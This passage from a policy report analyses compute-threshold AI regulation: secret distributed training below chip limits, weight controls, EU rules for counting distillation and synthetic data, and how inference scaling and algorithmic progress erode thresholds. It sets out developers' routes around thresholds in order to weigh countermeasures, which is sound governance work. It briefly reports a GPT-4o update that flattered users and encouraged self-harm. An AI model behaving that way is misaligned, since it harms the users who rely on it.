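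In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) built a simulator to estimate what such a network could achieve if every site stayed below the 16-chip threshold and had only an ordinary broadband connection. Over about two years, $1.6 million of hardware would be enough to exceed the treaty's 10^24 limit. Exceeding the EU's 10^25 would take $31 million, and California's 10^26, $3.8 billion. At 10^25, distributed training costs about three times as much as training in one place. Rahman concludes that the expense is unattractive today but that developers might accept it if regulation became a serious obstacle.

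The models would be worse than those totals suggest. Each site has only enough memory for a fairly small model, so the network would train that model on far more data than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion run would produce a model about as good as one trained with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and an efficient balance of size and data. That is roughly the estimated compute of GPT-4, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that distributed training can match current frontier models. Rahman considers this adjustment too harsh for moderately overtrained models, since developers overtrain on purpose to reduce inference costs, but this model would receive about fifty times the efficient amount of data.

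The larger estimates also extrapolate far beyond any experiment. The biggest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than half the treaty's limit, and many of the simulator's efficiency figures come from much smaller tests. Rahman considers it a robust finding that networks can cross the thresholds, but considers the exact costs above 10^26 FLOP very uncertain. The simulator assumes that the developer never runs out of good training data, which favors the developer.

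Rahman then rates possible countermeasures. Slowing down internet connections would work against private groups but would impose an extreme burden on everyone else. Watching internet traffic would achieve very little, because most traffic is encrypted and the volumes involved are ordinary. Three other measures look more useful:

- **A memory threshold.** The treaty counted only processing speed, and some chips have a lot of memory for their speed. MIRI has now added a second line at 1,280 gigabytes, the memory of 16 H100s. Rahman estimates that this makes a secret 10^25 run about 50% more expensive and requires about five times as many sites. MIRI's earlier announcement said the cost would nearly double.
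- **Chip tracking.** Distributed training wastes computation and so needs more chips in total, which are hard to obtain if a registry covers most of the supply. Rahman rates a registry that also verifies location as highly effective against private groups and moderately effective against states. Its weak point is the stock of older chips that nobody has registered.
- **Financial records.** A secret run on the scale of Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would need about $441 million of hardware. Auditors could look for purchases that a buyer has split up to avoid notice, as banks already do with cash deposits.

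Whistleblowers and inspectors would help too, since more sites mean more staff and more places to look.

This suggests that a registration threshold should count memory as well as speed, and that it works best when it forces a developer to use more sites and spend more. Secret pre-training has to be large, so it leaves such traces. Fine-tuning usually doesn't, because it can take place at one site with a handful of staff and without a network that someone might discover. The chips might cost half a million dollars, which is an ordinary purchase for a technology company.

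The memory threshold is a partial exception. Under Rahman's estimate, a site with 1,280 gigabytes can train a model of about 91 billion parameters. The example model has more than four times as many, so 16 chips could not fine-tune all of its weights in the estimated 65 days, a figure that counts only the arithmetic. Light fine-tuning needs much less memory and is also the hardest kind of training for classifiers to detect.

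### Keeping the weights in place

If there are too many unmonitored chips to find, a regulator could try to keep the weights away from them. Governments already control exports of AI chips, and could in principle require a licence to export weights as well. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued such a rule for the most advanced closed models, but in May, just before companies had to comply, it announced that it would rescind the rule.

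Export controls don't apply when a company fine-tunes its model on unmonitored chips in its own country, because the weights never cross a border. A rule to prevent this would have to cover every transfer, for instance by letting weights move only between registered facilities. The network taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose could help enforce such a rule, because an auditor could later demand an explanation for any large outgoing file. Guards would still have to stop people from carrying the weights out on a drive.

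Legitimate transfers make this harder. A company that serves customers around the world copies its weights to many data centres, and they can leak from any of them. The taps also protect only the buildings that have them. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verification between rival states, excludes data centres unknown to the verifier from its scope and describes the solutions to that problem as "more politics-shaped than they are technology-shaped".

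For closed models, controls on weights are still worth having. A developer has commercial reasons to guard its weights, and customers can fine-tune on the provider's chips without receiving the weights. These controls work best against thieves, careless partners and customers, and least well against the developer, which already has the weights and decides who else gets them.

### Testing the model again

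A regulator could instead test the model that people use, regardless of where it was fine-tuned. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) recommends that anyone who fine-tunes a model re-evaluate its safety, even if the change seems minor. Following this recommendation is voluntary, but a law could require the re-evaluation and bar companies from offering a model commercially unless its hash matched that of a tested version.

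This would deal with a developer that passes its test and then fine-tunes elsewhere, if it deploys the result openly. A model that a company uses only internally would escape unless the law also covered internal use. The regulator would need to confirm that the model under test is the one in use. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its work on verification mechanisms expects minimal versions of the necessary techniques soon, though existing chips may not be secure enough against a determined state. It also warns that AI capabilities are outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. Since harmless updates also change the hash, the regulator would need a short test for routine changes to avoid a backlog.

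Neither weight controls nor re-testing works once a model's weights have been openly released. Anyone can download the file, so there is no transfer left to license. Regulators also have no single company whose deployed model they could test, and a stranger can fine-tune a copy at home without showing it to anyone. Casper and colleagues contrast two OpenAI models. When an April 2025 update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

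Any protection for open models therefore has to come before release. One option is to filter the training data. Another is to fine-tune the model for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it can become, as OpenAI did in-house with gpt-oss. A regulator could require this test for every open model above a threshold and have someone other than the developer run it, since OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to publish.

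Such a test measures only what the methods available at the time can achieve, and people can still apply later methods to the published weights. Epoch AI proposes a "safety buffer", in which developers would restrict a model that is not yet dangerous if foreseeable improvements would make it so. Compute-equivalent gains range from 5 to 30, so nobody can say with much confidence how large that buffer should be.

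## Which computation counts towards one model

A counter on a chip can record how many operations the chip performed, but not which model they belong to. The total for a model depends on how we define which operations count towards it, and different definitions give very different totals.

Suppose the developer of the example model also trains a smaller one, with 100 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual formula, training takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. One trillion of the tokens are synthetic data, meaning data generated by a model. The example model generated ten trillion tokens, and the developer kept the best tenth. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating all ten trillion took 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 8 × 10^24 FLOP.

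| What the developer counts | Total for the smaller model | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the smaller model | 9.0 × 10^24 | No |
| Also writing the text it kept | 9.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Also writing the text it discarded | 1.7 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Also training the example model | 5.3 × 10^25 | Yes |

Meters on the developer's chips would give the same readings whichever row the law adopted. A developer free to choose would pick one of the first two. The EU uses the third, and Casper and colleagues argue for the fourth.

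### How the European Union counts

The AI Act's 10^25 threshold applies to the "cumulative" computation used for training. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, providers should generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. For the lower threshold of 10^23, they count only the operations that directly contribute to updating the parameters, so the same model can have a different total for each threshold.

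A provider that trains on its own synthetic data must count the computation that produced the text it discarded, because it could not have selected the best samples without generating the rest. It does not have to count the computation behind publicly accessible synthetic data, since it may be impossible to distinguish that data from other public text. If the developer in the example published all ten trillion tokens, its total would apparently fall back to 9.0 × 10^24, though its competitors could then use the data too. A provider that builds on existing weights or merges several models must count the computation used to train those weights or models.

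The guidelines also list computation that providers may leave out:

- evaluations and other tests that do not improve the model;
- research that helps only through lessons people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data;
- training the teacher, the model whose outputs a new model learns from in distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as one that scores answers during reinforcement learning;
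- recomputation, in which chips repeat part of the forward pass to save memory.

Some of these exclusions fit badly with the general rule, because a teacher model clearly contributes to its student's capabilities. The research exclusion may also become harder to apply as AI systems do more of the research, since its wording covers only lessons learnt by humans.

The Commission treats everything the provider does after the start of the large pre-training run as work on the same model, even after release. Work that another firm does on the provider's behalf also counts. A provider therefore cannot restart the count by renaming a fine-tuned version. Under an earlier draft, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, a provider's own modifications would have created a distinct model once they used more than about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Orrick's *EU Commission*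 (2025), which compares the two versions, notes that in the final text only other companies can create a new model by modifying an existing one. A provider can still start a new count with a new pre-training run. It can pass on much of what the old model learned by using it as a teacher, and it may leave the compute used to train that teacher out of the new count.

### When another company modifies the model

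Under the one-third test described earlier, another company that modifies the example model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $15 million in chip rental. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. The small run described earlier, at 0.1% of the original compute, would have to be more than 300 times larger to reach the threshold. Even a run at 1% of the original compute, more than fine-tuning typically uses, would reach only 3% of the threshold.

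The Commission made the threshold relative because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. It expects a modification of this size to significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or risk, but concedes that few modifications may currently qualify. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". Their duties then cover only the modification, unless the original model posed systemic risk, in which case they must also notify the Commission and take on the duties for systemic-risk models.

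This approach spares thousands of small firms from paperwork, but it doesn't cover the small runs that can remove a model's safety training. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg propose combining a compute threshold with an assessment of whether the modification creates or increases a risk. A meter could help apply the threshold, but it couldn't help assess the risk.

A modifier may not know how much computation the original model took. If it also cannot estimate the figure, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold:

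- 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of 10^25, if the original model poses systemic risk;
- 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a third of 10^23, if it does not.

For the example model, the fallback is about a quarter of the usual threshold. The difference is much larger for a model just below the systemic-risk line. A firm modifying a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP could normally use up to 3 × 10^24 FLOP without becoming a provider, but under the fallback it could use only a ninetieth of that. A run of 3.6 × 10^22 FLOP, the same size as the one on the example model, would then make it a provider. The firm's legal position could depend on whether the original developer had published the model's training compute. The strict fallback gives modifiers a reason to look for that figure. The law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the draft used a fixed threshold as the main test for systemic-risk models.

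None of this appears to have changed since July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, none of which affects how compute is counted. In late August 2026 the European Commission's website still offered the original guidelines. The Commission's AI Office has published further answers to questions, and CADE's summary of them, *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, mentions no new threshold. Experts and EU governments have pressed for an update to the 10^25 threshold itself. The Commission has the power to change it but had not committed to doing so by April 2026, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026).

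### Four loopholes and a 15% rule

Pistillo and Villalobos wrote while President Biden's executive order was still in force. They discussed four techniques that would let a developer build a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold: fine-tuning, reusing models, expanding models and inference.

A developer with a model below the threshold could continue training it on general data instead of training a larger one from scratch. Each stage could stay below the threshold even if their total exceeded it, and the executive order did not specify whether to add them. Pistillo and Villalobos recommend adding fine-tuning to the total only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several. They wanted to catch disguised retraining without making regulators track every small adaptation. The model-sharing site Hugging Face already listed more than a million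 models, including over 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama.

The 15% comes from asking how much extra training makes a detectable difference. In the experiments behind the Chinchilla model, the loss varied by about 1% through chance, so Pistillo and Villalobos required a fall of about 2% to be 95% certain of an improvement. They took loss to fall in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. If x is the extra training as a share of the original, then:

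(1 + x)^−0.15 = 0.98, so x = 0.98^(−1/0.15) − 1 ≈ 14.4%

They rounded this up to 15% to avoid false positives.

This calculation covers pre-training, and nobody tested it on fine-tuning. The Chinchilla researchers trained models from scratch on general text, whereas fine-tuning uses selected data and can improve a particular skill with far less computation. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute. The result also depends on measurement noise, and with half as much noise the same formula would give about 7%. The 15% line therefore shows roughly when a general improvement becomes measurable, not when a model becomes dangerous.

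The 15% rule would weaken the EU's present count. A provider that pre-trained a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuned it with 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP is now over the EU's threshold. Under the 15% rule it would fall below, because the fine-tuning is only 14.4% of the original computation and would not count. California's SB 53 also counts a developer's later fine-tuning, so both laws now close this loophole when developers fine-tune their own models.

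The other three techniques reduce the training compute a developer needs:

| Technique | Estimated saving | Proposal for the EU's 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse: an existing model helps to train a new one | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Lower it to 10^24 for such models, or cover every model whose teacher was above 10^25 |
| Expansion: the developer adds untrained parameters to a trained model | 20–76% | Lower it to 5 × 10^24, or to 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
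| Inference: the model does more computation for each request | About 100 times less training compute, in return for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Add the training compute that the extra inference replaces |

Reuse covers distillation and two methods from reinforcement learning. In kickstarting, a trained system guides a new one, which may outperform it. Reincarnation uses earlier systems to speed up the training of a new one. The evidence behind the tenfold figure is very mixed. In one study, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 2.5 times less compute, while another model reportedly needed 50 times less. Some other figures compare model sizes instead of training compute. Reincarnation reduced compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when the new system only had to match the old one, but by a factor of 2 to 5 when it had to do better.

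Many of the expansion studies used small, older language models such as BERT and GPT-2. For mathematics and coding, Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 100,000 to a million times as much inference could replace 1,000 to 10,000 times as much training. They doubt that many developers would exploit this, since every request would cost more. They acknowledge that current estimates come from experiments not designed to measure savings. The evidence shows that these savings are real, but it is too weak to support a legal threshold of exactly 10^24 or 5 × 10^24.

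The EU's guidelines, which came later, cover only part of this. They count the original model's training towards an expanded model's total, without adjusting for the computation saved. For distillation, they exclude the teacher model's computation, which is the opposite of what Pistillo and Villalobos proposed.

Pistillo and Villalobos warned that a developer could train an "incognito" teacher model above the threshold, never sell it, and use it to produce a marketable model below the threshold. The developer might still owe duties for the teacher, because the guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if the company uses it internally for processes essential to a product. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that in-house models are exempt. It is less clear whether training another model counts as an essential process.

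### Counting everything

Casper and colleagues propose seven principles for counting both the computation and the money that go into a model:

1. Count everything the developer spent on the project.
2. Leave out models and data that others have made openly available.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are not available.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
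6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
7. Update the thresholds and counting standards regularly, for instance every three or six months.

Casper and colleagues' first principle conflicts with 2024 guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies. That guidance was the only published counting method they knew of. As they describe it, the Forum would let the method depend on context, count only end-to-end training, and leave out recomputation and discarded branches, which are versions that the developer trained and then abandoned. Casper and colleagues object that developers could move much of their work into the uncounted categories. Both sides agree that developers should be allowed to estimate.

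Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, for which the Chinese company DeepSeek reported direct development costs of less than $6 million. DeepSeek had also improved the model by distillation from a stronger one, DeepSeek-R1, and the $6 million did not include the cost of training R1. Casper and colleagues conclude that the true cost was much higher. But DeepSeek had not disclosed what R1 cost to develop, so the example does not show how much the reported figure left out.

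Counting everything would stop a developer from lowering its total by moving work to uncounted steps. In the example at the start of this section, the developer would gain nothing by training a large teacher and releasing a small student. Counting everything would also treat similar choices alike. The EU counts the computation used to generate text that a developer then rejects, because the rejected samples made the selection possible. A developer that trains five versions of a model and releases the best has also made a selection, but it could argue that the other four don't count because its staff only used them to decide which one to release.

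The main objection to counting failed attempts is that they add computation without adding much capability. A developer that succeeded at the third attempt might report three times as much compute as one that succeeded at the first, for an equally capable model. Computation shared between models is also hard to assign. If one teacher trains twenty students, a regulator could add the teacher's whole training compute to each student's total, counting it twenty times, or divide it by twenty, which would reward the developer for making more students. Basic research that serves several models raises the same problem. Casper and colleagues accept that some ambiguity is inevitable and rely on the itemised reports to expose it. They also suggest that lawmakers might regulate developers or families of models, because two models may differ only by a little fine-tuning.

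Counting safety tests would give a developer close to a threshold a reason to test less, but both Casper and colleagues and the EU leave them out. They differ on whether to count training a model to refuse criminal requests. The EU counts it because it changes the weights, while Casper and colleagues would exempt it if the developer could show that it added no capability. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of pre-training compute, so counting it would push a developer over the threshold only if the developer was already within about 1% of it. Sparing developers this small burden hardly justifies asking auditors to judge what each run was for.

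The case for counting computation is strongest when it feeds directly into the finished model, as with training a teacher model or generating synthetic data that is later rejected. The case is much weaker for failed experiments.

### One model, several companies

A developer can also lower its total by sharing the work, as developer C did by passing its half-trained weights to a second firm. The EU's way of counting would prevent this. If the second firm worked on C's behalf, its half would count towards C's total. If it was independent, it would become a provider itself, because it would have used as much computation as the original training, far more than the one-third threshold. Its total would include C's half, because it started from C's weights.

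Casper and colleagues would also catch C if the two firms were formal partners. But if C published its half-trained weights and an unconnected firm finished the training, their exemption for open resources would leave C's half out of the second firm's total. They exempt open resources because the computation behind open models is often impossible to trace, and anyone can use such models anyway. To stop developers from exempting their own work in this way, they suggest that a developer should still count anything it released in roughly the previous six months.

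The EU's one-third test has a different gap, because it has no rule for adding up changes by unconnected firms. If three firms each added 30% of the original computation, together they would nearly double it, but each could claim to be below the threshold.

Some of the deciding facts are in contracts. When several organisations develop a model for a consortium, the guidelines usually treat the coordinator as the provider, but this depends on the case. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the provider's online service, the Commission suggests that control over the weights may decide whether the customer or the provider modified it, though the operations on the chips could be identical either way.

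### What a meter adds

Once the law has settled what counts, a meter makes it harder to leave computation out. In the compute accounting described earlier, each entry would also have to name a model and a category, and the entries would have to add up to the meter's total. In the example, a developer that reported only the computation for the text it kept would still have to account for 7.2 × 10^24 operations. It could mislabel them as work for customers, but an auditor could then ask for the customers' records. The itemised reports that Casper and colleagues want would be much more useful if they could be checked against such a total.

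For small developers, the total may be enough without any labels. At the speed assumed for the example model, about 790 H100s would take a full year to perform 10^25 operations. A company that had fewer H100s and no other chips, and had used no earlier models or data, would be below the EU's threshold for a year's work under any definition.

For larger developers, the meter's reading needs correcting. Recomputation can repeat the whole forward pass, which adds two operations per parameter per token to the usual six. The meter could then show 4.8 × 10^25 FLOP for the example model, when the total under the EU's rules is 3.6 × 10^25. To know how much to subtract, an auditor would need to see the training settings or re-run part of the training.

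Training records would help auditors apply the rules on existing weights. If each run's record included a hash of its starting weights, an auditor could match it with the final weights of an earlier run, even at another firm, and add together the computation used in both runs.

A meter on the developer's own chips would still miss computation the developer bought from others, such as that used to generate synthetic data with another company's model. The developer may not know how many operations that took, but it has a record of the price. This is one reason Casper and colleagues want a separate threshold for cost.

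## Capability that training compute does not measure

Training compute is only a proxy for capability, even if the law defines it clearly and a perfect meter records every operation that counts. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do. A developer can get more capability from the same amount by training on the outputs of another company's stronger model, letting the model compute for longer before answering, or using better algorithms.

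### Learning from another company's model

In distillation between companies, a developer sends prompts to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. It can also use the rival's model to clean its training data or grade its own model's work. The computation that made the rival's model capable ran on the rival's chips, so the developer's training compute total does not include it.

In February 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models on a large scale. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports that they generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) attributes 151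 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, and another 23 million to Moonshot. All these figures are Anthropic's own counts of its competitors' conduct. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American policy group, classes the earlier figures as allegations that nobody has independently verified.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, converted the February figures into tokens in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, the total is between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Training the example model on 400 billion extra tokens would raise its training compute by less than 3%, which a verifier who watched only total compute would barely notice.

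How much such data helps is disputed. Three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, take the strongest position. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' AI development and "not merely a supplement". It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 months after R1. Either the agencies mean later versions of DeepSeek's models or the list is wrong.

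*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that companies in such a competitive market would not invest in distillation unless it paid off. That is a fair inference, but distillation could pay off without being decisive, since answers from a model are cheap compared with chips. CNAS explains that nobody has measured the effect directly because an experimenter would have to train the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. That would cost hundreds of millions of dollars and require data that outsiders do not have.

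Lambert thinks the February data could meaningfully improve a model's later training but was not a crucial factor, and that DeepSeek's share was negligible. The main reason is that in reinforcement learning, the developer has to generate the model's attempts on its own chips, and a rival's answers cannot replace them. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), written from inside the industry, also argues that distilled data mostly gives a model a starting point and that the big improvements come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Later in the year, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important as developers do more reinforcement learning.

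The agencies say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5, but Lambert thinks the timing makes any effect from Fable 5 unlikely. Most of the Moonshot requests described in Anthropic's September report went to Opus, a different Claude model. This fits Lambert's account slightly better but is not conclusive.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that distillation can reduce the compute a developer needs several-fold, but probably not tenfold. The savings depend heavily on the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, the small model scored 84% on a mathematics benchmark, against R1's 97%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions on which guessing would score 25%, it scored 34% against R1's 72%. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, and some of it measures savings in data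 or model size, which do not translate directly into compute.

Even a fourfold saving would matter to a regulator. A developer could match the example model, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, using only 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold of 10^25. If Anthropic's account is right, the companies broke its terms of service and lied about who they were. Doing so did not breach any compute threshold, and they were evidently trying to get better models, not a lower compute total. Anthropic identified them from payment methods, network addresses and request records, not from monitoring the chips used for training.

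Distillation requires a stronger model to exist first, and if that model is above the threshold, its developer should already have assessed it. A regulator may therefore know about a dangerous ability before it spreads. But Anthropic warns that a distilled model lacks the original's safeguards, and says its own research found that such a model can help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the exchanges copied from the original contain little about them.

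### More computation for each answer

A model can often give a better answer by writing out a long chain of reasoning first, or by producing many answers and selecting one. Both take more inference. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes between using this extra inference in deployment, to answer users, and using it in training, to produce material for the next model.

A training-compute threshold does not count extra computation used in deployment. Ord cites an estimate by Epoch AI that ten times more inference can improve performance as much as three to ten times more pre-training. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP uses 10,000 times more inference and performs like one trained with 10^27. Ten thousand is four factors of ten, so the estimate implies an equivalent increase in pre-training of between 3^4, or 81, and 10^4 times. The model would perform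 like one trained with anything from 8 × 10^25 to 10^28 FLOP. Even the lowest figure is above the EU's threshold, though it is below California's 10^26.

The cost depends on how many answers someone wants. A dense model with 30 billion parameters, trained on 5.6 trillion tokens, takes about 10^24 FLOP to train and about 6 × 10^13 FLOP to write a 1,000-token answer. Using ten thousand times as much compute on one answer would take 6 × 10^17 FLOP, or 25 minutes on one H100 at the speed assumed for the example model. At $1.80 an hour, that costs 75 cents. Real inference usually runs less efficiently, but a person who needs ten good answers could still easily afford them. A company that wanted to give a million such answers a day would need about 17,000 H100s.

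Extra inference therefore matters most for misuse that depends on a few difficult tasks, such as finding out how to make a weapon. Ord makes this point about stolen weights, noting that a thief who wanted to run a large business would still have to pay for a lot of inference, but one with a handful of questions would not care about the cost. Inference is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year.

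Performance often stops improving after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten, and a 10,000-fold increase may be beyond that point for many tasks. Extra inference also works best when someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming.

Computation inside training is easier to count. A developer can use a model's slow, careful answers to train a new model that gives equally good answers quickly, then repeat the process with the new model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. It used its current network to search thousands of possible continuations, trained the network to predict what the search would choose, and searched again with the improved network. After 40 days it played at a professional level without search, and with search it was far stronger than any human. Ord wrote in October 2025 that no laboratory appeared to have made the full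 cycle work for language models, and he was unsure whether the cycle would work for them.

Under the EU's rules, compute used to generate training data counts towards the total, so this kind of inference should push a model over the threshold. Ord worries that a company could greatly improve a model in private before its release triggered any duties. The Commission's guidelines do cover some internal use, however.

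Even if a check counted all the computation used in training, some operations would add more capability than others. Epoch AI, writing with Google DeepMind staff, compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o1, which they think OpenAI built from GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond and 50% on difficult mathematics problems, while o1 scored 77% and 95%. They estimate that the additional training used less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that using the same amount for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. Part of the gain came from longer reasoning at inference, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the additional training.

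Large amounts of reinforcement learning can also achieve little. Ord reports that xAI used roughly 10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning for Grok 4, without a clear improvement in performance. A threshold based on total training compute would overrate Grok 4's capability and underrate o1's.

The software around a model can also make it more capable without extra training. A coding assistant that can run programs, search files and correct its mistakes can do more than the same model in a chat window.

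### Better algorithms

Developers keep finding model designs, data and training methods that achieve the same result with less computation. Estimates of how fast this happens differ enormously, but *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that nearly agree, with the compute needed halving every six to eight months (a factor of roughly three to four each year). These are Epoch AI's estimate for training compute, an estimate from *The Price of Progress* based on the cost of running models, and a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

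*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tried a more direct method, looking for models that reached an earlier model's capability with less compute than any before them. The compute needed fell by a factor of 2 to 400 per year, with a median of about 10. The researchers had few models to compare and call the method quite unreliable.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives an estimate at the high end, that the training compute needed to reach a given capability level falls 60-fold each year, or halves every two months. For each of a series of capability levels, it finds the models that set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute and fits a line through the records. The estimate is an average of the slopes, with subjective weights. A commenter on the LessWrong version thought 60 was too high for several reasons, but also thought 3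 was too low.

Much of the disagreement is about what to include. Estimates based on pre-training leave out distillation and later training, while MIRI's method includes anything that lets a newer model match an older one with less training compute. Some of the 60-fold fall may therefore come from companies training on each other's models. Including that effect makes sense for a regulator who wants to know how soon others can reproduce a dangerous model, but adding a separate saving for distillation would then count it twice.

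The table shows what three rates would mean for a capability that now takes 10^25 FLOP to train. At the speed assumed for the example model, one H100 performs about 1.3 × 10^22 operations a year.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after two years | Time until one H100 could do the training in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 6 years |
| 10 times | 10^23 FLOP | 3 years |
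| 60 times | 2.8 × 10^21 FLOP | 20 months |

The last column counts only arithmetic and ignores limits on memory and data. It also assumes that progress continues at the same rate and helps small developers as much as large ones, which may be wrong. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and data. Both changes save more compute at larger scales. Since developers were also increasing their compute about fourfold a year, much of what looked like progress over time may have come from building bigger models. If so, someone with a single chip would gain much less than the table suggests.

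However, nobody disputes the direction. *The Closing Window* (2026), which gives the full range of 3 to 60, warns that regulation based on compute would probably become infeasible if one consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model.

### Strong models below the thresholds

Some strong models are already below the thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1, released in January 2025, with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold. R1 scored 80% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for o1 is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, ten times the R1 figure but still below California's threshold. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at an estimated 5 × 10^24 FLOP, is also below the EU's threshold.

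Newer models do not always use more training compute than older ones. A September 2025 article listed on Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page explains why OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for the earlier GPT-4.5, and predicts the reverse for GPT-6. Training compute figures for 2026 models are harder to find. SCSP reports that Kimi K3 scored 158 on Epoch AI's capability index, against 163 for Claude Fable 5, but these scores cannot show whether K3 is below a compute threshold.

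Epoch AI attributes the sparing use of compute by companies like DeepSeek to a shortage of chips, caused partly by American export controls, and does not mention legal thresholds. A company with few chips has good reason to save compute even without a legal threshold. R1 therefore looks like a case of efficiency, as with developer B in the earlier example, although staying under the thresholds could have been a second motive.

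R1 and gpt-oss-120b are examples of strong models that fall below the EU's training compute threshold, but they give no positive evidence that either developer was aiming to stay below it. Their estimated compute is 40% and 50% of the threshold, which is not especially close, and two estimates are too few to reveal a pattern. Better evidence of intent would be an internal document, testimony from staff, or a cluster of models just below a threshold.

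### Compute as a first filter

Ord describes a fierce debate over whether compute thresholds are useful. Among the critics, he cites the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Heim and Koessler, on the other side, argue for using compute as an initial filter.

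A filter does little harm when it catches a harmless model, because the only result is an unnecessary evaluation. But if it misses a dangerous model, the law may never require an evaluation. Distillation, extra inference and better algorithms all cause misses, so calling the threshold a filter answers only part of Hooker's objection.

A stronger defence is that compute still predicts which companies lead. Epoch AI concluded that companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably could not catch up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or distilling their models, because the leaders can also use most compute savings, such as better algorithms. Ord notes that large models also benefit from extra inference. Large companies may also have an advantage in finding new methods. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the biggest algorithmic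 advances of the past needed large amounts of compute to develop and test.

The record fits this argument. Epoch AI finds that American companies, which have the most compute, have developed every model at the frontier since 2023, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months. It estimates that the best open-weight models have been four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026.

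Those short gaps also show the limit of the defence. Compute is good at identifying the most advanced models, but a model that was dangerous in January does not become harmless by May just because a better one has appeared. Society may have had time to prepare, for example by repairing software that the first model could attack. Otherwise, a later model that matches the first poses much the same danger, and it may have been trained with less compute and have fewer safeguards.

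### Whether updating can keep pace

Defenders also say that lawmakers can change a threshold. Epoch AI and its co-authors from Google DeepMind accept that regular updates could account for better pre-training algorithms. They doubt that a new number would be enough for distillation and reasoning training, because nobody understands well how each kind of computation contributes to capability. Ord suggests adding a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models trained to use a lot of inference. He admits that this would blur the clear line that makes the present system attractive. Regulators could also rely more on capability tests.

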